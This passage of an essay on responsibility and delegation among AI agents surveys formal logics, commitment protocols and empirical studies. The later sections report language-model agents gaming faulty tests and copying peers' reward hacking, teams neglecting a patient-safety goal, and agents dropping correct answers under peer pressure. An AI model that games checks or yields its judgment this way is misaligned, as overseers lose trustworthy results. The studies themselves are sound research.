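Under the success axiom, SxA implies that A holds, so x is not responsible for A whenever A does not hold. The workshop has no room on the right day, so nobody is responsible for the room in the S sense, not even the venue agent that accepted the job. The same was true before the venue agent had booked anything. S and T therefore cannot express who is responsible for an open task or a failed one, the two cases in which a delegator most needs to know.

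Norman and Reed's own discussion of an air crash raises this problem. They write that the manufacturers and maintenance engineers were responsible for providing a safe aircraft, and imagine an inquiry finding that the manufacturers failed in that responsibility. This is a normal way to talk, but in their logic responsibility for a safe aircraft would imply that the aircraft was safe. Adding F does not help much, because "responsible for its being possible that the aircraft is safe" is a far weaker duty than the one the manufacturers had.

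The open duty is part of the social commitment instead. In a 2007 paper, Reed and Norman separate accepting an order from fulfilling it. An agent told to make sure a report is on someone's desk tomorrow accepts or refuses straight away, but counts as responsible for fulfilling the order only once it has satisfied the order "whole-heartedly", an idea they take from the philosopher C. L. Hamblin. The agent must keep to a plan that would produce the result, act on it at every step, and succeed. It does not meet this standard if somebody else finishes the report without its knowledge.

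The venue agent's position therefore depends on how the task turned out:

| What happened | Commitment | Responsible in the S sense |
|---|---|---|
| The venue agent accepted, but has not booked a room yet | Open | No |
| The deadline passed without a room | Broken | No |
| A room became available through someone else's efforts alone | Not fulfilled by the venue agent | No |
| The venue agent followed a plan and got the room | Fulfilled | Yes |

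S and T are thus better suited to giving credit for finished work than to assigning work. A record of responsibilities needs to keep an entry for the assignment even if the work fails.

As an alternative, *A Logic of Agent Organizations* (Dignum and Dignum, 2018) separates attempting something from succeeding and reduces responsibility to initiative, meaning that a certain role has to start work on an objective. A role can have the initiative for an objective that nobody has reached yet. In the paper's simplified model, however, an attempt fails only if another agent interferes, so rain could not make an attempt to hold the workshop outdoors fail.

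### Responsibilities that an agent cannot give up

Conte and Paolucci (2004), in *Responsibility for Societies of Agents*, hold that an agent is responsible for a harm if it had the power to prevent or reduce it, whether or not it caused the harm. They call this primary responsibility. Passengers who see a crime and do nothing share responsibility for it, while a child may cause damage without being responsible. Because primary responsibility comes with power, an agent cannot give up the responsibility at will, only the privileges that came with it.

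Conte and Paolucci hold the delegator responsible for what it could have stopped. A coordinating agent that still has the user's request and can still stop the deposit is therefore responsible for the $1,000 loss, even if it told everybody that the venue was the venue agent's job. Norman and Reed also leave the delegator responsible, but for what it achieved through another agent.

Power to prevent harm is a very broad test, though. If every agent in a team can read every message, each could have noticed the wrong date, so all would be responsible for it. The test might also reward an agent for arranging not to know, for example by deleting the user's request after passing the task on. Conte and Paolucci allow extenuating factors to reduce an agent's responsibility, but leave open how to measure the amount.

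Their second kind, task-based responsibility, is narrower. An agent takes it on by accepting a task or role, and is always responsible to a particular party. In their example, Mary agrees to send an urgent fax for her colleague John. John then counts on her. He expects her to send it, believes she knows he expects it, and stops concerning himself with the fax. If she fails, he has wasted the effort of finding her and lost the chance to get it sent another way.

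How much Mary has taken on depends partly on custom. Sending a fax normally includes checking the printed receipt to see that every page went through, so if she leaves without looking, she hasn't done the task. She doesn't have to phone the recipient to ask whether the pages are legible, unless she and John agreed on that. Office workers can rely on a shared idea of what sending a fax involves, but agents built by different companies may not have one, so the delegator should state which checks belong to the task.

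John can stop thinking about the fax, but he may still be responsible if something goes wrong. Conte and Paolucci imagine that the machine is out of order and that John may have known this when he asked Mary. If he did know, he would have some primary responsibility, by their definition, for harm that a warning to Mary could have prevented.

When a delegatee delegates further, it becomes harder for outsiders to see what was passed on and what was kept. Conte and Paolucci expect responsibility to be diluted among agents that work side by side, but hidden when agents delegate down a hierarchy. They suggest using computer simulations to find out which is preferable for which tasks, but offer no results of their own.

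### What the coordinating agent should keep

The coordinating agent should pass the search for a room to the venue agent but remain liable to the user. The user chose the coordinating agent, gave it the whole budget, and may not know that the venue agent exists. The coordinating agent also chose the venue agent and can replace it, so it has more power than the user to prevent a bad booking.

The date check is different. Since the coordinating agent has the original request, it should keep the work as well as the liability. The rest of the workshop could follow the same approach:

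| Task | Who does it | Who is liable to the user | Further delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and book a room | Venue agent | Coordinating agent | Only to pay the deposit |
| Compare the booking date with the user's request | Coordinating agent | Coordinating agent | None |
| Pay the deposit | Payment agent | Coordinating agent | None |
| Arrange the food | Catering agent | Coordinating agent | None |
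| Find another room if the venue cancels | Coordinating agent | Coordinating agent | With the user's permission |

If the deposit is lost under this arrangement, the coordinating agent must answer to the user for the loss and for failing to notice that the date was wrong. It can then require the venue agent to explain how it misread the date. The payment agent must account to the venue agent for one payment, and it will have little to explain if it sent $1,000 to the venue named on the booking.

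## Delegating to a group without losing the responsible agent

In this arrangement, every task has one agent to do it and one agent to answer for it. But a delegator can also give a task to a team. If a user tells four agents to "make sure the workshop has a room", each might have to look for one, or it might be enough for any one of them to look. If the workshop ends up without a room, it is unclear which of the four has failed.

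### Telling everyone and telling the group

Norman and Reed, following the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, distinguish two ways of addressing a group. "All of you stand up!" addresses it distributively, so every member has to stand. "Someone shut the door!" addresses it collectively, so one member is enough. Some instructions are harder to classify. "Form a circle!" requires several people but perhaps not everyone, and "Flip the switch!" goes wrong if two people obey, because the second flip undoes the first.

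Each kind has a weak and a strong version. Norman and Reed's distributive example is a request that Alice and John complete their timesheets by tomorrow. Their collective example is a request that at least one of them prepare a presentation on next year's financial plan. In the table, S stands for responsibility for a state of affairs, as before, and ∨ means "or". The letters a and j stand for Alice and John, Q for Alice's completed timesheet, R for John's, and P for the finished presentation.

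| Instruction | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Both complete their timesheets | SaQ ∧ SjR | Sa(SaQ ∧ SjR) ∧ Sj(SaQ ∧ SjR) |
| At least one prepares the presentation | SaP ∨ SjP | Sa(SaP ∨ SjP) ∧ Sj(SaP ∨ SjP) |

Suppose John forgets his timesheet. Under the weak version, the group has failed, but Alice has done everything the instruction required of her, since nobody told her to remind him. Under the strong version, Alice and John are each responsible for both of them doing their part. Alice must then see to John's timesheet as well as her own, by the maxim that whoever acts through another has acted. If John's timesheet is late, she has failed too.

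The weak collective version is even less useful. If nobody prepares the presentation, John and Alice can each point out that the instruction never required them in particular to do it. The strong version makes each of them responsible for making sure that at least one of them does it, so John can't just assume that Alice has started. Under the "whole-hearted" standard for fulfilling an order, he may fall short even if Alice produces an excellent presentation without his knowledge. He would at least have to ask her about it.

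The strong versions make sense only if members can influence one another. An agent that cannot see its peers' work or send them a message would have responsibility without authority, which Sommerville lists as a fault.

### Teams of a minimum size

A delegator may need more than one member but fewer than all of them. Norman and Reed's example is a meeting that at least two of three agents, x, y and z, should attend. If μ is attending the meeting and T stands for responsibility for an action, x's part of the instruction is:

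Sx((Txμ ∧ Tyμ) ∨ (Txμ ∧ Tzμ) ∨ (Tyμ ∧ Tzμ))

The brackets contain the three possible teams: x and y, x and z, or y and z. The instruction gives y and z the same responsibility. Suppose x and z agree to go, and then z falls ill. Both teams that include z are now impossible, which leaves x and y. If y finds out that z is ill, it therefore has to attend, even without a new instruction.

A minimum of one agent gives the strong collective version, and a minimum equal to the whole group gives the strong distributive version. But the definition sets no maximum, so "At least one of you must pay the deposit" allows two agents to pay it, which would cost the user $2,000 instead of $1,000.

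The number of possible teams grows quickly. For a group of m agents and a minimum team size of n, it is m!/(n!(m − n)!), where m! means m × (m − 1) × ... × 1.

| Agents in the group | Minimum team | Possible teams |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 70 |
| 16 | 8 | 12,870 |

Each of the 16 agents has the whole list of possible eight-agent teams in its part of the instruction, so the full formula would contain 205,920 entries. Anyone can check the result without the list by counting whether eight agents did the work. Planning is harder because each agent has to work out which team is forming, and if all 16 expect the others to step forward, no team forms. A delegator who names the eight agents reduces the list to one team.

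### Power, coordination and control

Norman and Reed deliberately leave a group's internal structure out of their definitions. Royakkers, Grossi and Dignum, in *Organizational Structure and Responsibility* (2006), argue that this structure determines who is responsible when a group's plan fails. They describe the structure through three relations between roles.

| Relation | What it does | What follows if the plan fails |
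|---|---|---|
| Power | One agent can give another a task, which the other is then obliged to do | The delegatee may have caused the failure, but the agent that the plan named still answers for the task |
| Coordination | One agent must pass on what another needs to know | An agent that kept back the information may have caused the failure, and the agent that lacked it is not to blame |
| Control | One agent must check whether another has done its task | The checking agent must now get the task done itself |

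Royakkers and colleagues give the example of an editorial board. The chair forgets to tell a member to review some papers within a week, the member doesn't review them, and the board misses its deadline. They say the member helped cause the failure but is not blameworthy, because blame requires that the member knew about the task, or at least could have known. Blame also requires that the member was capable of doing the task.

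Under their rules, an agent with power over another can pass on its work but always keeps the responsibility that the original plan gave it. Ben Ghorbel-Talbi and colleagues let a delegator give up the responsibility as well as the work. The stricter rule seems better for a group because the plan always shows who is responsible for each part, however often the members pass the work around.

Control is the relation a delegator is most likely to forget. The coordinating agent had power over the venue agent and passed on the details of the workshop, but no agent had to check the booking afterwards. Adding a checker raises the problem of who checks the checker. Royakkers and colleagues acknowledge that this could go on forever and include only one layer of informing and checking in their model.

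### When nobody is responsible, or several agents are

A group can also decide in a way that leaves no single member responsible for the result. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) count an agent as responsible for a bad outcome if it could have prevented the outcome whatever the other agents did. If the agents act in turn, each knows the earlier choices. A responsibility gap is a bad outcome for which no agent is responsible in this sense, and diffusion of responsibility is one for which two or more agents are responsible.

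One of their examples of a gap is clemency for a prisoner on death row. In many US states, the prisoner escapes execution only if a clemency board supports the petition and the governor then grants it.

| Board | Governor | Result | Who could have guaranteed clemency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not support | Cannot overrule the board | Execution | Nobody |
| Supports | Refuses | Execution | Governor |
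| Supports | Grants | Clemency | No execution to explain |

In the first row, the governor had no power to save the prisoner. The board had no sure way to do so either, because the governor might have refused. Many people would still hold the board responsible, since its decision made the execution certain. Jiang and Naumov mention that the board would be responsible under a different definition of responsibility, so whether there is a gap depends partly on the definition.

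The order in which agents act can close a gap. In another example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition that requires a woman and a man from each team to wear the same colour at the opening ceremony. Each owns a red, a white and a blue costume. They forget to coordinate, turn up in three different colours, and lose their place.

| Order of choosing | Who could have guaranteed a match |
|---|---|
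| All at once | Nobody |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles |
| Bob, Ann, Charles | Ann and Charles |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann |

Only the last order leaves exactly one person responsible. But ordering does not always work. Reversing the order of the board and the governor leaves a gap, because clemency still needs both. Ordering also cannot remove diffusion that exists when everyone acts at once. If fish die only when two factories both pollute a river, either factory could have saved them, whichever decides first.

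Jiang and Naumov's main result is how hard it is to test for these faults when each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and a short logical formula describes which outcomes are bad. Ruling out gaps means checking that, for every bad outcome, some agent had a choice that would have prevented it whatever the later agents did. Jiang and Naumov prove that this problem is Π3-complete and that ruling out diffusion is Π2-complete. Computer scientists expect no fast general method for problems at either level. Surprisingly, ruling out both faults together is only Π2-complete. Listing every combination of choices makes the test for gaps easier, but 30 agents with two options each have more than a billion combinations.

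A delegator could avoid the test by letting one agent decide everything. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that when agents take turns and know all earlier moves, avoiding diffusion requires something close to this. The process must be an "elected dictatorship", in which the group's moves always lead to a point where one agent can secure any of the possible results. With only two agents, one of them must have this power from the start. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), they show that when agents know all earlier moves, elected dictatorships are exactly the processes without gaps.

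Responsibility can still be diffused when one agent has this power. Under the US Constitution, Congress can reject a bill, or pass it and override a veto, so in Naumov and Tao's model it can secure either result. But if the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because either could have made it law.

These proofs cover responsibility for every result, good or bad. Jiang and Naumov count only responsibility for bad results, and they find many processes that have neither gaps nor diffusion and are not special cases. Naumov and Tao's proof about diffusion also excludes simultaneous decisions, such as a paper ballot. In a majority vote among three or more people, no voter can guarantee the result alone, so the vote avoids diffusion without a dictator but has a gap.

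Diffusion in this formal sense is sometimes worth accepting. If the coordinating agent checks the venue agent's booking, either agent can prevent a deposit for the wrong date, so both are responsible if it is paid. Removing the check would end the diffusion but make the loss more likely. It is better to keep the check and record each agent's part in it.

### Do agents hold back in a team?

Psychologists use "diffusion of responsibility" to describe how people who would step in if alone hold back when others are present. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect among language-model agents. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

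The program had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, meeting the safety goal required treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all using the same model.

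With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so a more capable model does not reliably make a team safer or less safe.

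The researchers then tried to bring the teams back to the level of a single agent:

| Change to the team | Result on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Coders review one another's work | Did not close the gap |
| Shared group chat | Helped partly with two models |
| Every coder is personally responsible for overall safety | Did not close the gap |
| Coders report safety concerns to the project manager | Did not close the gap |
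| One coder is the safety lead | Worked with three models, uneven with two |
| Safety lead and a written safety specification | Worked reliably |

Naming one coder as lead, responsible for overall safety, usually helped, but making every coder responsible did not. The latter arrangement is close to Norman and Reed's strong distributive version. The comparison is imperfect because the two duties differed. Each coder had to fix any safety problem it observed, while the lead had to ensure that the finished program met the safety goal. A coder working on one module might never run the whole program, and so might never observe a problem. Part of the lead's advantage may therefore come from having to check the finished program.

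An agent can also abandon its own correct answer to agree with its peers. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports 22,500 runs on three sets of test tasks in which models were told that their peers had reached a consensus, though no peers were present. Some models stopped working properly on the task, and others reached the right answer and then replaced it with the majority's. Beyond a certain number of reviewers, adding more made the results less accurate.

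### Whether peers hold one another to a rule

Joint responsibility relies on members correcting a peer who breaks a rule. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what they do instead in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Vaid instructed agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

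In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. The record usually labelled each piece of code "accepted" or "rejected", depending on whether it had passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. The figures below come from several experiments with one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
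| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| An accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A cheat in the record after review by an AI agent, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat, and a warning from an honest agent | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, and the same warning | 82% |

Even in the first round, when the record was empty and team members had no example to copy, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the 68 single agents who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team members who had an empty record and did not read it.

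To see how far cheating could spread from a single agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Another 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

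How well a warning worked depended on when and where it appeared. A chat message naming the faulty test and the rule worked well before the cheat was accepted in the record, but much less well afterwards. A note in the record from an honest agent made almost no difference. When the cheat had no label, more warnings helped. With one cheater in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

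The label explains only part of this, because most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". A cheat gives other agents a working method as well as a sign that the team tolerates it. The habit did not always last. An agent that went straight on to a second problem cheated there in 70% of cases if it had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, and in 32% if it had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

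Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments used only programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the percentages may not carry over to other work. But similar behaviour has appeared without a planted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that found fraudulent mathematical proofs in a shared library while looking for good techniques. Vaid notes that some agents in that swarm reported the cheating but had no way to stop it.

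A team cannot rely on peers alone to enforce a standard. An agent that sees a breach may warn the others, but it may also copy it. Even a reviewer that catches nearly every breach may act too late if other agents have already seen the breach. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, delivering warnings before acceptance, and letting honest agents reverse an acceptance. In one experiment, telling agents in one line that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

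### One lead or joint responsibility

The delegator should name one lead for anything that must be true of the whole result, such as the right date on every booking. The lead needs a duty to check the result, the authority to stop the work, and a backup.

Joint responsibility suits tasks in which any member can replace another, such as ensuring that two of three agents attend a meeting. The group should be small, and its members must be able to find out who has agreed to do what. Otherwise, the strong versions of an instruction give every agent a duty to intervene without the information it needs.

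The two can work together if the other members have a narrower duty to warn the lead before it accepts a result. In the workshop, the coordinating agent would be the lead for the date, and the venue, catering and payment agents would have to report any date other than 12 March. The catering agent might notice a different date when it asks the venue agent for the delivery address. If it said nothing, it would have to explain its silence to the coordinating agent, but the coordinating agent would still answer to the user for the wrong date.

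## Setting up commitments that bind both sides

The catering agent would owe an explanation for not reporting a wrong date only if it had agreed to report one. Researchers who study teams of agents usually represent an agreed duty as a social commitment, a promise from one agent to another. A commitment specifies the agent responsible for a result and the agent it answers to, and each can be changed with a separate operation.

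### A promise from a debtor to a creditor

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defines a commitment as a relation between three agents and a condition:

C(x, y, G, p)

The debtor x makes the promise, and the creditor y receives it. The discharge condition p is what the debtor promises to bring about. The context group G is the organisation or community that both belong to, whose rules apply to the promise and which settles disputes about it. The debtor is therefore responsible to y for p, which is why Chopra and Singh, in *The Thing Itself Speaks*, treat the debtor as the account-giver and the creditor as the account-taker.

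Many promises depend on something else happening first. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, write these as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent) and give the example of a bookseller called Bookie:

C(Bookie, Alice, $12, book)

Bookie commits to delivering the book if Alice pays $12. Her payment "detaches" the commitment, so Bookie now owes her the book unconditionally. Delivery discharges the commitment, and failure to deliver after payment violates it. If Alice never pays and Bookie never delivers, the commitment expires without a violation.

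Bookie's offer binds only Bookie. *Service-Oriented Computing* (Singh, 2019) gives students a protocol in which the customer, by accepting the offer, commits in return to pay if the goods arrive. Each party has then promised to act if the other does, so one of them must still act first.

Someone other than the creditor may benefit from a commitment. Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, gives the example of a shipper who promises a merchant to deliver a package to a customer. The customer gets the package, but the shipper is accountable to the merchant. Likewise, the workshop's guests will use the room but have no claim on the venue agent.

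A commitment doesn't depend on what the debtor intends. An airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats is committed to every passenger, although it can't intend to seat them all. This makes commitments convenient for software, because an observer can work out what an agent has promised from the messages alone.

Castelfranchi wants a stronger definition, in which the creditor has the promised result as a goal and both parties know this. Singh objects that a university offering a student an assistantship is bound as soon as it posts the letter, before the student has read it. Singh's definition seems more practical for agents that exchange messages over a network, but it means one party may be unaware of a commitment.

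### Six operations on a commitment

Singh lists six operations:

| Operation | Effect | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor takes on the commitment | Debtor |
| Discharge | The commitment ends because the condition holds | Whoever brings the condition about, normally the debtor |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | Debtor, within the group's rules |
| Release | The debtor no longer has to keep the promise | Creditor or context group |
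| Delegate | Another agent becomes the debtor | New debtor or context group |
| Assign | Another agent becomes the creditor | Creditor, if authorised, or context group |

Without limits on cancelling, agents could put little trust in a promise. A group could forbid cancelling, allow it freely, or make it depend on another commitment. For example, the venue agent might be free to cancel its promise to pay a deposit only if it has also cancelled the booking. A commitment can also take effect when another one fails. In one of Singh's examples, a merchant that breaks its promise of a discounted sale must refund the payment within nine days.

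Even honest agents can disagree about which commitments exist. Suppose Bookie cancels the offer just as Alice sends her $12, so that their messages cross. Alice believes she has bought a book, while Bookie believes she paid too late. Chopra and Singh recommend that the parties agree beforehand whether a payment or a cancellation takes priority. They prove that if agents follow this and four other principles, a debtor will recognise every commitment its creditor is counting on once all messages have arrived and the agents have sent any updates they owe. The proof assumes that the network delivers every message and keeps messages from one agent to another in order.

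### Changing the debtor or the creditor

Suppose the venue agent has promised the coordinating agent a room. Delegating this commitment changes who is responsible for the room, and assigning it changes to whom that agent answers:

| | Debtor | Creditor |
|---|---|---|
| Original commitment | Venue agent | Coordinating agent |
| After delegation | Second venue agent | Coordinating agent |
| After assignment | Venue agent | User |

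In Chopra and Singh's scheme, each change takes two messages, an instruction and then a promise from the agent that will owe the room. To delegate, the venue agent instructs the second venue agent, which then makes its own promise to the coordinating agent. To assign, the coordinating agent instructs the venue agent, which then makes a promise to the user.

"Delegation" can also mean that the new debtor answers to the old one. Kafalı and Torroni (2018), in *COMODO*, distinguish the two meanings with the example of Amazon and the courier UPS. In explicit delegation, UPS promises the delivery to the customer. In implicit delegation, UPS promises it to Amazon, and Amazon is still bound by its own promise to the customer. The workshop uses implicit delegation throughout.

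With implicit delegation, a delegator can break its own commitment even if every delegatee meets theirs. In Kafalı and Torroni's example, Amazon must deliver by hour 36, but its agreement with UPS allows delivery until hour 45. If the package arrives at hour 40, Amazon has broken its promise even though UPS has kept its own. The customer may not know that UPS was involved until the package is late. A delegator should compare each new deadline with the one it has already accepted.

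### Whether the first debtor stays bound

If the second venue agent fails, the coordinating agent will need to know whether it can go back to the first one. Research on commitments gives different answers. Singh's 1999 definition makes the new agent the debtor, which suggests that the old one is free. Kafalı and Torroni's explicit delegation cancels the original commitment. But in Chopra and Singh's basic version, the first debtor stays committed unless it sends the creditor a separate cancellation. Singh's teaching slides likewise describe the first debtor as "ultimately responsible".

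In commercial law, a party that delegates a duty generally remains bound by it. New York State Senate's *Delegation of Performance; Assignment of Rights*, a section of the state's commercial code, keeps the delegating party responsible for performance and liable for breach. It also bars delegation if the other party has a substantial interest in having the original party do the work. RVCC's *Third-Party Rights*, a chapter of a business law textbook, adds that the party owed the duty can often pursue the delegatee as well. Someone who assigns a right, by contrast, normally no longer holds it.

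It makes sense to treat a change of creditor differently from a change of debtor, because a new debtor may be less competent than the old one, while a new creditor usually leaves the debtor with the same work.

Agents should follow the same default, under which delegating a task never frees the first debtor unless the creditor releases it. Otherwise, a debtor could hand a difficult task to an agent that was bound to fail, then end its own commitment simply by sending a cancellation. If the task is to book a room, a single booking satisfies both agents' promises, so the creditor does not get two rooms.

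### Who can release an agent from its promise

This default works only if agents know who can release them from a commitment. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in a simulated workplace chat. An assistant promises a team member to do something later, such as book a room once the agenda is final, and then somebody cancels the request. The only people who can release the assistant are the creditor (here, the team member), anyone the creditor has named, and anyone the operator's policy authorises. A manager cannot release the assistant on seniority alone.

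The models made opposite mistakes. Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 69% of runs after the creditor had directly cancelled it, often having acknowledged the cancellation a few turns earlier. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when an ordinary colleague told it to. It probably forgot the promise in some of those runs, because it also dropped 31% of the promises that nobody had cancelled.

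A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a promise made the larger models much less likely to accept invalid cancellations, but it did not stop the smaller ones from carrying out promises they had been released from. The smaller models also needed to keep track of whether they still owed the promise. When Wei and colleagues let the agents keep a ledger of their promises, Qwen3.5-9B carried out only 6% of released promises, down from 67%. With the ledger but without the policy, the models recorded between 42% and 85% of invalid cancellations as genuine. Using both raised the accuracy of another model, gpt-6-luna, to 83%, from 49% with the policy alone.

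Wei and colleagues also gave the models a note listing each open promise and its creditor, but the note didn't record when a creditor cancelled a promise. Of the four models that often carried out cancelled promises, three did so more often with the note, since it still listed those promises as open. A record of who answers to whom therefore needs to show the current status of every entry.

### Adding a duty for the delegator

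Singh's commitments do not require the creditor to do anything while it waits. This is risky in a delegation chain because the creditor has usually promised the same result to someone else. If the coordinating agent waits until the deadline to find out there is no room, it has already let the user down.

*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) adds a duty for the delegator. In this mechanism (RCM), the delegatee is the debtor, so once it accepts a task, it must do the work and report any change that matters. The delegator must manage the request, monitor the work, and step in if something threatens the result. Its duty starts when it makes the request and lasts until the delegatee declines or the commitment ends.

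RCM represents a commitment from delegator i to delegatee j as a record with three parts:

C = ⟨d, s, ρ⟩

The first part, d, describes the delegation, s is its current status, and ρ lists the responsibilities that each party has at that status. The description has six parts of its own:

d = ⟨id, v, i, j, g, τ⟩

Here id identifies the delegation, v is the version of the proposal, and g is the outcome the delegator wants. The terms τ cover the delegatee's role, scope, permissions, budget and timing. They also include an activation condition, which must hold before work starts, and a completion criterion for judging the result. The record includes the budget, deadline and standard that ordinary agent protocols leave out. The version number prevents an agent that accepted one proposal from being held to another.

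A commitment can have nine statuses:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Requested | The delegator has made a proposal, and the delegatee owes nothing yet |
| Agreed | The delegatee has accepted that version |
| Detached | The activation condition holds, so the work is now due |
| Executing | The delegatee has reported that it has started |
| Discharged | The delegator has checked that the result meets the criterion |
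| Violated | The delegator has checked that a due result is missing or a constraint was broken |
| Cancelled | The delegator has ended the commitment before completion |
| Released | The delegator has freed the delegatee without recording a violation |
| Expired | Time ran out before the parties resolved the commitment |

The agents change these statuses and keep one another informed through a set of standard messages:

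| Message | Sender | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Delegator | Opens a delegation and states its terms |
| Accept or decline | Delegatee | Answers a particular version |
| Query or communicate | Either | Asks a question, passes on information or requests help |
| Notify | Either | Reports an important change, and for the delegatee also progress and problems |
| Submit, then verify | Delegatee, then delegator | Presents evidence of the result, then checks it |
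| Revise | Either | Proposes new terms, which need fresh agreement |
| Update or terminate | Delegator | Changes the status or ends the commitment |

An agent sees only the commitments it is party to. At each step it can work on a task it has accepted, delegate part of that task, or manage work it has already delegated. Fixed rules block any action that does not fit the commitment's status. For example, an agent cannot start work on a task that has only been requested, or reopen a commitment that has been discharged.

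### The venue commitment from start to finish

Under RCM, the workshop's venue commitment could go as follows:

1. The coordinating agent proposes a room for 12 March with the deposit paid, for at most $4,000, by 12 February. The status is "requested". The coordinating agent must already follow up its request, but the venue agent owes nothing.
2. The venue agent asks how many people will attend. The two agents settle on a second version, for 40 people, and the venue agent accepts it. The status becomes "agreed".
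3. The terms say that work starts when the user confirms the number of guests. The user does so, and the status becomes "detached".
4. The venue agent reports that it has started, which makes the status "executing". It also asks the payment agent to send the deposit once the coordinating agent has approved the date. The payment agent accepts, so the venue agent is now a delegator too.
5. The venue agent sends in a provisional booking for 21 March. The coordinating agent compares it with the user's request and asks for a correction. The status doesn't change, because inadequate evidence is not yet a violation.
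6. The venue agent corrects the date, the coordinating agent approves it, and the payment agent sends $1,000.
7. The venue agent submits the final booking and the receipt. The coordinating agent checks both, and the status becomes "discharged".

This commitment needs to include the deposit. When a commitment ends, RCM also closes or releases the commitments that support it, depending on their terms. If the venue commitment covered only the booking, discharging it could end the payment agent's task before the deposit was paid.

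If the venue agent had found nothing by 12 February, the coordinating agent would have marked the commitment "violated", closed it and looked for another venue agent. The catering agent could have carried on in the meantime. In the experiments, an agent could contact up to two candidates in each attempt.

Some of RCM's statuses differ from the usual ones in ways that could cause confusion. The delegator cancels in RCM, rather than the debtor as in Singh's scheme, so a delegatee that wants to withdraw after accepting has to ask for new terms or a release. "Expired" normally means that a promise's condition was never met, but in RCM it can also describe a task that the delegatee accepted and never finished. Someone reading the record later could mistake a broken promise for a harmless lapse. RCM also lacks the pending status in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*,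 which lets agents suspend a commitment and resume it later.

A more serious weakness is that the delegator decides whether the delegatee has succeeded. Singh wanted the condition judged objectively and referred disputes to the context group, but RCM's record has no such group. If the coordinating agent rejected a good booking, the venue agent could send more evidence but could not appeal. RCM also has no status for a delegator that fails to monitor. The coordinating agent's neglect would show up only in its own commitment to the user, so the mechanism gives both sides duties without giving the delegatee an equal right to complain.

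### How well the mechanism worked

Nguyen and colleagues compared RCM with ten other ways of coordinating agents. In some, agents broadcast messages or debate each other. Others use fixed roles and workflows, or workflows that a program has optimised. Each team had 16 agents running on either Qwen3-4B, a small open model, or OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers ran every set-up three times and gave all methods the same tasks, tools and budgets.

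Two of the four benchmarks, AIME25 (competition mathematics problems) and HumanEval (164 short programming problems), do not require agents to work together. RCM scored highest on both with Qwen3-4B. With GPT-5.4, it tied for first on AIME25 and came 1.5 points behind the best method on HumanEval.

The other two benchmarks involve practical work with software services. Claw-Eval has 300 tasks, some with deliberate tool errors, and Claw-Eval-Live has 105 tasks based on current business workflows. Nguyen and colleagues divided the tools at random among the agents, so that no agent could finish a task alone.

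| Benchmark | Model | RCM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval | Qwen3-4B | 63.0 | 44.3 (AgentVerse) |
| Claw-Eval | GPT-5.4 | 72.8 | 66.5 (AgentVerse) |
| Claw-Eval-Live | Qwen3-4B | 61.4 | 59.5 (Sparse MAD) |
| Claw-Eval-Live | GPT-5.4 | 79.4 | 71.9 (AgentVerse) |

The Claw-Eval results are impressive. With the small Qwen model, RCM scored higher than nine of the ten other methods did with GPT-5.4. Scores varied by only a point or two between runs, so luck probably doesn't explain the results, except perhaps the 1.9-point lead on Claw-Eval-Live. But scattering the tools made delegation unavoidable, which suits a mechanism built for it. Neither model is among the strongest available now, and a stronger one might monitor its delegatees without explicit instructions.

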